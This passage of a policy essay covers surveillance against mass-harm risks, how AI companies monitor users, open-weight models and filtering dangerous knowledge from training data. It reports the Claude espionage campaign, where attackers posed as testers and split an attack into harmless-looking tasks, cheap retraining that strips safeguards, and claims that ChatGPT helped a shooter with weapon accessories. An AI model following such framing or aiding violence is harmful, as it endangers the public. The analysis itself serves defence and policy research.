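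Bostrom also thinks a government might have to build the system before it knew of any black ball. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how to use it to kill millions. The authorities might then have only days or hours to act, but a reliable system would take many years to build. They could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on fully.

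He endorses something more limited. He argues that the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He explicitly does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. He suggests starting with biotechnology, for example by running background checks on staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting the public buy the machines. These measures would cap access and monitor a fairly small group. He warns that they would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

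### How vulnerable the world is

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) proposes a "friendly world hypothesis", roughly the opposite of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that even with governments no stronger than today's, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable. In a friendly world, society can leave basic research open and ban the occasional bad product, such as leaded petrol.

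Nielsen believed something like this for most of his life but now doubts it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants might never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so a chemist with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the deserts alight. Until they learned enough chemistry to do this, the inhabitants would have had every reason to think their world was safe. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations and knows of no such recipe for Earth.

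By 2026 Bostrom preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes with its technology and institutions. Fire is his example of a danger that society has made manageable. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, building codes and ways of detecting fires. Nobody tries to make matches that can't burn down a house. Buildings might one day protect people from germs in a similar way. This kind of adaptation doesn't limit what people can learn or what they can say in private, but it is expensive. American spending on fire safety covers one hazard in one country, and it is more than a quarter of what Bostrom's tags would cost for the whole world.

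Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, relies on defence even more heavily and wants faster research. In his simplest example, the urn holds one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote. If humanity stops inventing, it survives *T* more centuries until a natural disaster kills everyone. If it draws the balls one at a time, it has an even chance of getting the antidote first and surviving indefinitely. Its expected survival over the next *N* centuries is then *N*/2, which exceeds *T* once *N* is greater than 2*T*, and drawing both balls together would be better still.

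A commenter on the essay replied that discovering an antidote does not mean having it ready. An attacker only has to use a weapon once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere. This seems right, and it makes a capability ceiling useful, because a pause between discovering a danger and releasing it leaves time to distribute the defence.

Another commenter objected that vaccines and masks were irrelevant, because a technology they could stop would not be a black ball. Tabarrok answered that surveillance is then necessary only by definition. Both have a point. Bostrom's definition excludes technologies that defenses like these could stop, so the disagreement is about whether any technology fits it.

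### People who want mass destruction

Very few people want to kill millions, and most of those who do lack the skill. In response to this point, *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had attracted more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. Its leaders first predicted the apocalypse and later tried to cause it, and the cult's attacks killed dozens. According to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people.

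That gap suggests that Aum lacked competence more than willingness or material. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would greatly increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence". If so, restricting who can use a highly capable model directly limits access to that competence. Watching people who might want to use it helps only if the authorities notice them in time, and most of Aum's own members did not know about the weapons.

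Surveillance might also enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people into joining it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković calls for more research. But even a small effect could matter, because some black balls would need only one attacker.

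### The risk of tyranny

Bostrom lists ways his system could go wrong. A despot could use it to prevent rebellion, or a majority could force its views on everyone else. People who thought every remark was on the record might become guarded and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that a better way existed.

AI makes the danger more immediate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and an international market that spreads the equipment beyond authoritarian countries. Falling costs would make Bostrom's tags affordable to every government, whatever its purpose.

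Bostrom's main safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories, so that no person has to see the recordings of innocent people. This could protect privacy quite well, but it would do less to prevent tyranny, because whoever chose what the monitors looked for could include protest meetings. The Clipper chip's split keys were a simple version of shared control, and the chip attracted few buyers.

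Nielsen is extremely reluctant to accept the panopticon, but he does not dismiss surveillance altogether. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet Apple and similar organisations seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. He wants researchers to find out why, and to design "provably beneficial surveillance" with very strong guarantees of liberty, though no such design exists yet.

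Tabarrok argues that a worldwide surveillance state could itself cause the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent. At least 15% of the population might strongly resent it, and if the state killed them, the deaths would reach Bostrom's own threshold for devastation. The state would also want dangerous weapons to stay in power. And a government that has the power to solve a problem may still not solve it. Tabarrok notes that economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country still has them.

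Bostrom replies that refusing to build a surveillance system now may not prevent one later. A frightened government could build a much worse one after the first attack, and a careful project started in calmer times might forestall that. This is possible, but it depends on the system staying in careful hands for decades.

### From danger to surveillance

Bostrom's argument for policing assumes that some future technology will let one person kill millions. It also assumes that the instructions have spread and that the materials are everywhere, so that nobody can quickly remove them. The first assumption alone does not imply that governments must watch everybody.

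Glass and batteries fit that description, but plutonium does not. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. His published remarks led at least two people to work out plausible home-made designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is still hard to get. Because governments guard the material, they do not have to watch everyone who understands the physics.

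A highly capable AI model is more like plutonium as long as it stays on its developer's machines, because governments can focus on watching a few companies. Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, the situation becomes much more like Szilard's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises surveillance as a possible safeguard for a world with broad access to advanced AI.

Nielsen expects access to models without the usual restrictions to spread, because military organisations and open-source groups will want them. Removing restrictions can also be cheap. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents. A capability ceiling would therefore have to apply before developers released the weights. Bostrom's surveillance tags might never be necessary if the ceiling held until good defences were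 in place, but his argument would be as strong as before if it failed sooner.

Surveillance might fail as well. Bostrom says its feasibility depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them from behaviour that society wants to allow. A freedom officer could fairly easily spot somebody wiring a battery to a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, but growing a dangerous virus may look much like working on a vaccine, and the officer would have to know enough biology to tell which it was.

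## How AI companies monitor their users

Large AI companies already monitor how people use their models. Their staff have the same problem as Bostrom's freedom officers, because a request from someone planning an attack can look just like one from someone preparing a lesson or writing a novel.

### From a request to a ban

A safeguard classifier usually scores a request first. If the score is high, the company can block the answer or send the conversation to a human reviewer, who can close the account. In a few cases the company also tells the police. For some uses, companies check identity before they give access. Since 2025, for example, OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through its programming interface.

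Classifiers flag some harmless conversations and miss some concerning ones. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared the flags from Anthropic's classifiers with the ratings of a Claude model, which scored conversations for concern from 1 to 5. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of similar conversations. But the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They also often flagged Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about a creature's combat statistics. And they missed many concerning conversations, flagging only 31% of those in one group where users wanted unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

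Anthropic uses Clio to find patterns that are visible only across many conversations. A Claude model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few users. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another removes descriptions that still contain private information. Anthropic's analysts see the groups, not the conversations. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

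When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum group size and the last privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to accounts. The company has found a network of automated accounts producing keywords for search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke its rules. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is of little use against a lone attacker, because a single extreme conversation doesn't form a pattern.

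Monitoring designed to hide individuals may still sometimes expose them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that held invented medical chats. They planted conversations in the data and, knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, recovered the person's illness in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic opened the tool to some outside researchers in August 2026 and reported that a third-party audit had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations.

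### What monitoring has caught

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation.

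The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time, so a classifier that judged each request alone had little evidence of an attack. The attack was easier to recognize from the whole pattern of activity, since Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, closing accounts and warning victims as it went, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

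Since 2024, OpenAI has reported closing accounts that belonged to Russian and Iranian influence operations. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024), the company described how Doppelganger, a Russian operation, used OpenAI's models to write social media comments in five languages and to translate and edit articles for its websites. In August 2024, OpenAI closed the accounts of an Iranian operation, Storm-2035, which had used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites that posed as news outlets, some progressive and some conservative. The Iranian group also ran about a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram, but most of the posts OpenAI found had few or no likes, shares or comments.

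Losing ChatGPT presumably slowed both groups, but it did not remove the articles they had already published. These are also the companies' own accounts of their successes, and they don't show how many similar operations nobody noticed. The share of misuses caught, one of the quantities in Anderljung and Hazell's formula, is therefore unknown even for the companies that monitor most.

### What the companies keep

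The espionage campaign helps explain why companies want to store conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can stretch over many sessions and accounts, so software will miss the misuse if the company checks each exchange separately and then discards it. But thieves can steal stored conversations, and courts can order companies to hand them over.

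The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer accounts, and its *API and data retention*, which covers businesses that build on its models.

| What Anthropic stores | For how long |
|---|---|
| A consumer chat after the user deletes it | Up to 30 days |
| A consumer chat that the user lets Anthropic train on, without identifying details | Up to 5 years |
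| A chat that the safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |
| The safety scores of a flagged consumer chat | Up to 7 years |
| Business use of the Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable | 30 days, with some exceptions |

Many businesses prefer "zero data retention", under which the AI company does not store their requests or the model's answers once it has replied. Classifiers still check each exchange as it happens, and despite the name, Anthropic keeps their results. It may also keep the text of flagged exchanges and anything the law requires it to keep. The arrangement does not cover features that need storage, such as uploaded files, or consumer accounts, whether free or paid. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

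When Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule with its Fable 5 model, many customers in regulated industries found it hard to use the model under that rule. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers, including large American banks, to design an alternative. The customer stores the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches them for signs of misuse and sends any alerts to the customer's staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to find people to deal with the alerts.

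Sending the warning to the customer suits a bank that worries about stolen passwords or a rogue employee. It would do less against a customer that was planning the misuse itself.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep zero retention for eligible business customers and previewed a system that looks for risks across several exchanges. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal, and nobody at the company would read the exchanges. OpenAI had not yet published the technical details when it announced this in August, so outsiders could not check whether the system could detect risks this way while keeping zero retention.

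### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The German broadcaster DW reports that the attacker fatally shot their own mother and stepbrother at home, then killed six more people, five of them children, at the local secondary school and died by suicide.

OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required before it would contact the police. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who came back missed a second account,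 which the company discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

The classifier had therefore worked, and the dispute is about what people did with the result. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026).

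Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack, but they would have had eight months to try. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media investigation alleging that, in the months before the shooting, ChatGPT advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and engaged in violent fantasies. If this is true, a model that refused might have helped as much as a call to the police.

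### A million false alarms

OpenAI set a high threshold for reporting users because, it has argued, reporting too many people itself causes distress, for instance when officers turn up at a user's home. The size of this problem depends mostly on how rare real attackers are.

Suppose that an AI company has a billion users and that 100 of them are planning mass harm. Its detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else, which is much better than the classifiers in the Clio study. It finds 99 planners. It also flags 0.1% of 999,999,900 innocent people, or about a million. The odds that a flagged user is a planner are

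$$\frac{100}{999{,}999{,}900} \times \frac{0.99}{0.001} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}100}$$

The first fraction is the odds before anyone runs the detector, and the second is how much more often the detector flags a planner than an innocent user. If the detector's errors are independent from one flag to the next, each further flag multiplies the odds by 990 again, so requiring several flags helps greatly.

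| Independent flags required | Planners found | Innocent users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 98 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 97 | 1 |

In practice, a detector tends to flag the same innocent users repeatedly. A crime novelist whose chapter sets it off on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday. If the ordinary work of one in ten wrongly flagged users looks suspicious every time, about 100,000 innocent users will remain flagged however many times the company runs the same test. A second signal is much more useful if it comes from a different kind of evidence, such as a group of accounts that share a payment card or send requests faster than a person could type.

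Narrower screening also helps. Suppose only a million users ask for advanced help with virology, and 80 of the 100 planners are among them. Running the detector on that group alone finds 79 planners and flags about 1,000 innocent people, but it misses the 20 planners who wanted other kinds of help. The company also has to know who belongs to the group. It can scan everybody's requests, which monitors as many people as before, or it can open its virology functions only to people who apply and prove who they are. The second method partly caps access, and it lets the company avoid monitoring most users.

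How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. Reviewing each of the million flags for ten minutes would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for about 83 people, which a large AI company could pay for. The police could not reasonably visit a million homes, and even if reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms, they would still report about 10,000 innocent people to the police. A lower threshold for reporting would have included the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but also more innocent people.

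### What Canadian governments asked for

BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that Canadian federal ministers were disappointed by a meeting with OpenAI in February, and that the justice minister threatened legislation unless the company changed quickly. OpenAI then promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, wanted more, and asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

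The legislation followed in June. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says that a chatbot service would have to interrupt a conversation when a user expressed an intention to hurt themselves or others, and direct the user to human help. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP. The bill does not require companies to report each case. According to Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, they would instead have to publish their policies and statistics, which the law firm McCarthy Tétrault notes would include how often they notify the police. These figures would show how closely real monitoring resembles the example above.

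British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September, Sharma also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

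Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a civil liberties group, thinks the bill already goes too far. In The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Neilson argues that a company would have to examine every conversation to find the ones it must interrupt. He says that because the duties are vague and penalties can reach 3% of global revenue, companies would report doubtful cases to be safe, and the police would receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read.

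The government says the bill would not make companies proactively monitor all harmful content, but Neilson seems right that software can't interrupt a conversation it hasn't scanned. Large companies already scan conversations, so the bill might change what they do with the results more than how much they scan. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's own review, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the main rights that the bill engages.

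The record of what OpenAI knew is in dispute. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company in February for its policies and for details of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's interactions with its products, and ordered it to produce them in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

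### The cost to lawful users

The best-known measurement of self-censorship under surveillance predates ChatGPT. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the NSA was collecting. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, over 32 months before and after the news. Average monthly views fell by about 20%, and their previously rising trend turned downwards. Reading an article about al-Qaeda is legal, and nearly everyone who stopped must have been harmless.

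Penney could do this because Wikipedia publishes its traffic. To repeat the study on chatbots, an outsider would need regular counts of conversations on sensitive subjects, which AI companies hold but do not routinely publish. The effect could be larger than on Wikipedia, since people tell chatbots about their health, their work and their worst thoughts. It could also be smaller, because many users may not realise that anyone is checking. Neilson predicts that users will avoid subjects such as extremism, crime and mental illness. If they did, some people with violent thoughts would also keep quiet, and companies would be less likely to notice them or direct them to help.

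The evidence about businesses is better because they complained. Customers with lawyers and large budgets found 30-day storage hard to accept, and Anthropic built them a system that lets them hold the logs themselves. People with consumer accounts don't have that option, even though they may be discussing a divorce or an illness.

Governments can also demand data that companies store. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as part of a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The obligation lasted until that September and did not apply to business customers with zero data retention. The affected users were not suspected of anything, but their chats were covered because OpenAI had the records.

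Cheap analysis makes such records more valuable to a state. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026), who worked on the Snowden reporting, recalls that the NSA collected far more than it could examine. When Congress asked for successes, the agency could cite only a donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. Ball thinks AI has removed the limit on how much an agency can examine. At Clio's rate of $49 per 100,000 conversations, sorting a billion would cost about $490,000, which almost any government that could obtain them could afford.

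### The gap that open-weight models leave

This monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models that people run on their own machines. A user banned by OpenAI can switch to such a model the same day, though it is some months behind the best. If someone used one in an attack, investigators would have no company logs to search.

The safety case against releasing the most capable weights rests on this and on the fact that a developer cannot undo a release. A mistake in monitoring a closed model is easier to correct. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI changed its criteria for reporting users, and the new criteria applied to everyone at once.

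The case for releasing model weights is that some people need a model nobody can monitor. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describes a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read her requests, a government can demand them, and a spy or a disloyal employee can steal them. Closed models also generally require a credit card from a bank the company trusts, which excludes billions of people. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has helped activists use AI to build apps for prisoners' families and tools for organising protests more securely.

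Gladstein probably overstates the case in calling open weights the only way a dissident can use AI safely. The danger depends on which government is asking the company for the user's data. Iran has little power over a company in California, but a country where the company does business has much more. Gladstein's point about theft applies everywhere. A company's promise of privacy also protects a dissident less than it protects a bank, because the bank can sue and the dissident may be in prison.

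Both arguments depend on how capable a model people can run at home. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone cannot yet power the assistants that activists need, and that running capable models locally is still at an early stage. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that people can run the larger open models on rented cloud machines. For now, dissidents and would-be attackers must both choose between a weaker private model and a stronger one on someone else's computer. As home computers improve, both will be able to run stronger models privately.

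A ban in one country would not close the gap either. Masnick notes that the leading Chinese models tend to be open-weight, and argues that American restrictions would only lead the rest of the world to build on them. In July 2026, Nvidia organised a letter defending open weights, which more than 150 companies signed. OpenAI and Google joined after a few days, but Anthropic had not signed when Masnick wrote. The letter stresses competition and businesses' wish to control their own data, and its argument does not depend on the example of the dissident.

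A developer who wants to publish a model's weights and still prevent some misuse has to change the knowledge stored in the model before releasing it.

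## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

The narrowest limit on an AI model's capability would exclude only dangerous knowledge. Anyone could then use the model for everything else, and nobody would have to read their requests. The simplest method is for the developer to filter hazardous texts out of the training data.

The difficulty is deciding which documents to delete. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that internet text comes in a huge number of languages, filtering software makes mistakes, and whether a text is harmful depends on its context. A developer who filters badly may discover this only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

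### How filtering works

*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, describes a filter in unusual detail. The researchers started with 24,453 documents related to biological threats and had a language model list the key terms in them. Software then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents passed this check and went straight into the training set.

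Documents with at least two of the terms went to a classifier. A classifier trained on labelled examples can often distinguish a paper about altering a virus from a news story about a hospital outbreak, which a list of words can't do. The researchers had trained theirs on almost 200,000 documents, some of which experts had labelled. It gave each document a score, and the software deleted documents that scored above a threshold.

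The last step was to train a model from scratch on what was left, reusing some of the text to keep the total amount the same. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips and used less than 1% as much compute as training.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the word search flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a short final stage, including many harmless ones, because the researchers preferred to delete too much rather than too little.

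### What the filtered models knew

The *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion weights each and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the standard version of this test, always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

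On the harder version, the filtered models scored at about chance level, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge.

The general knowledge test covered 53 subjects but not virology, which the researchers left out because it overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. They also left virology out of their separate test of harmless biology. The finding that filtering did not harm unrelated abilities is sound, but it doesn't cover students who want to learn how viruses work, who are among the people most likely to lose something from filtering.

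The filter also held up fairly well when the researchers retrained the models. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models improved over 10,000 steps but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Retraining on harmless text, which companies often do to adapt a model to their work, quickly weakened one of the older safeguards but not the filter.

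Ten thousand steps is not much work, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time. *Deep Ignorance* treats the difficulty of assembling high-quality hazardous text as a more promising obstacle, since the research collection it used and the tests cost over $200,000 to make.

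The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology in the final stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and sometimes raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Filtering works better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers had deleted toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this is because a model can learn a precise technical fact only from the few documents that contain it, but needs no special knowledge to be abusive.

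### Mixed results at AI companies

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents in each. At a medium model size, which they did not specify, filtering lowered the score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they calculated the share of knowledge removed as

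$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

or a third. Tests of harmless abilities, including chemistry and biology, showed no significant drop. The result is encouraging but small. The unfiltered model was less than nine points better than guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove, and two thirds of it was still there afterwards.

Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to check a filter in advance. They had no labelled documents, so they had a Claude model write harmful and harmless examples. The classifier that did best on these examples needed too much compute to run on every document, so they used it to double-check what a classifier needing less compute had flagged. The combination failed, as models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained on everything, perhaps because real documents did not look much like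 the invented ones.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that a later study found this filtering ineffective. They can't say exactly why it failed when the other two experiments succeeded, because companies rarely publish how much text they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it.

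This secrecy would be a problem for any government that wanted to require filtering. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it". An inspector can estimate a training run's compute from outside the building, but would have to see the training data or test the finished model to find out what a developer had left out.

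Some companies now present filtering as a safety measure for their most capable open models. O'Brien (2026), a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, gives the example of Moonshot, a Chinese company that says it filtered the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reuters reported in a headline that Moonshot had curbed the model's hacking ability, but O'Brien thinks the results on Moonshot's own tests look weak.

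### Deleting words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless document, and a model can learn from even a little text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a few French words.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. A classifier marked the relevant words in each document, and the training software either ignored them or replaced them with a blank. The largest model had 1.8 billion weights, too few to show much dangerous ability, so as a stand-in the researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

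Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they deleted whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one answered a health question by saying that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The filtered models also knew slightly less about biology, but their knowledge of other subjects was unaffected.

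Rathi and Radford found that the models trained with blanks were good at refusing questions about the removed subject, although a model that knows nothing about a subject might be expected to be bad at this. After some training to refuse, these models turned down medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and they still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed was much worse at telling the two kinds of question apart.

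Medicine was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but it gives a good idea of what users would lose under a broad filter. Someone with a bone cyst would get nothing useful from this model, whatever their intentions.

### Removable modules

A developer could partly avoid that drawback by keeping the dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the network. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about viruses, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the next word, but training mostly changes the module. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up in the module, which the developer can later delete.

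The researchers tested GRAM on a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text. Deleting a module removed the knowledge almost as well as never training on the subject, and was about as resistant to retraining. Since each module can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 2^4, or 16, models. With filtering alone, a developer would have to train all 16 separately.

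GRAM may also tolerate poor labelling better than filtering does. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, filtering missed the unlabelled hazardous text and the model trained on it. With GRAM, much of that knowledge still ended up in the right module.

Earlier experiments had found similar effects. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), researchers steered 20 words associated with virology into one part of a model with 700 million weights, then deleted that part. The model got much worse at predicting text about hazardous biology and only a little worse at predicting ordinary text. But the 20 words included "vaccine" and "tumor", so the deletion would also have removed knowledge that doctors use. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a refined version of the method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. One of the filters in that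 comparison also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

With a method like this, an AI company could offer a model's virology knowledge only to vetted laboratories, without searching every user's conversations for questions about viruses. An open-weight developer could publish the model without the virology module.

So far, GRAM is only research. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The largest test model had 5 billion weights, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could help anyone carry out a task.

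### Models of genes and proteins

Some biology models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and their developers usually publish the weights. Filtering this data is easier in one respect, because databases already label which sequences come from viruses. Evo 2's training data covered genomes from all forms of life but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that the filtered model was much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly worse for other proteins.

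In a 2025 study, researchers partly undid these exclusions by training Evo 2 further on excluded genomes, which improved some of its dual-use abilities. They could not tell how much of the gap with an unfiltered Evo 2 they had closed, because nobody had trained one.

Maiwald and colleagues could measure this because they trained both kinds of model. They used the design of ESM-2, an earlier protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 5% of the database, and their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. In one test, they had the models rank mutations by how much each would affect a protein, then compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. Such predictions can help vaccine designers, but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

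The table shows how much the correlation with the laboratory results improved between the smallest and the largest model.

| Proteins | Gain without filtering | Gain with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models got nearly all the benefit of greater size on non-viral proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones, so the filter was quite precise. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and some other viral families showed almost none.

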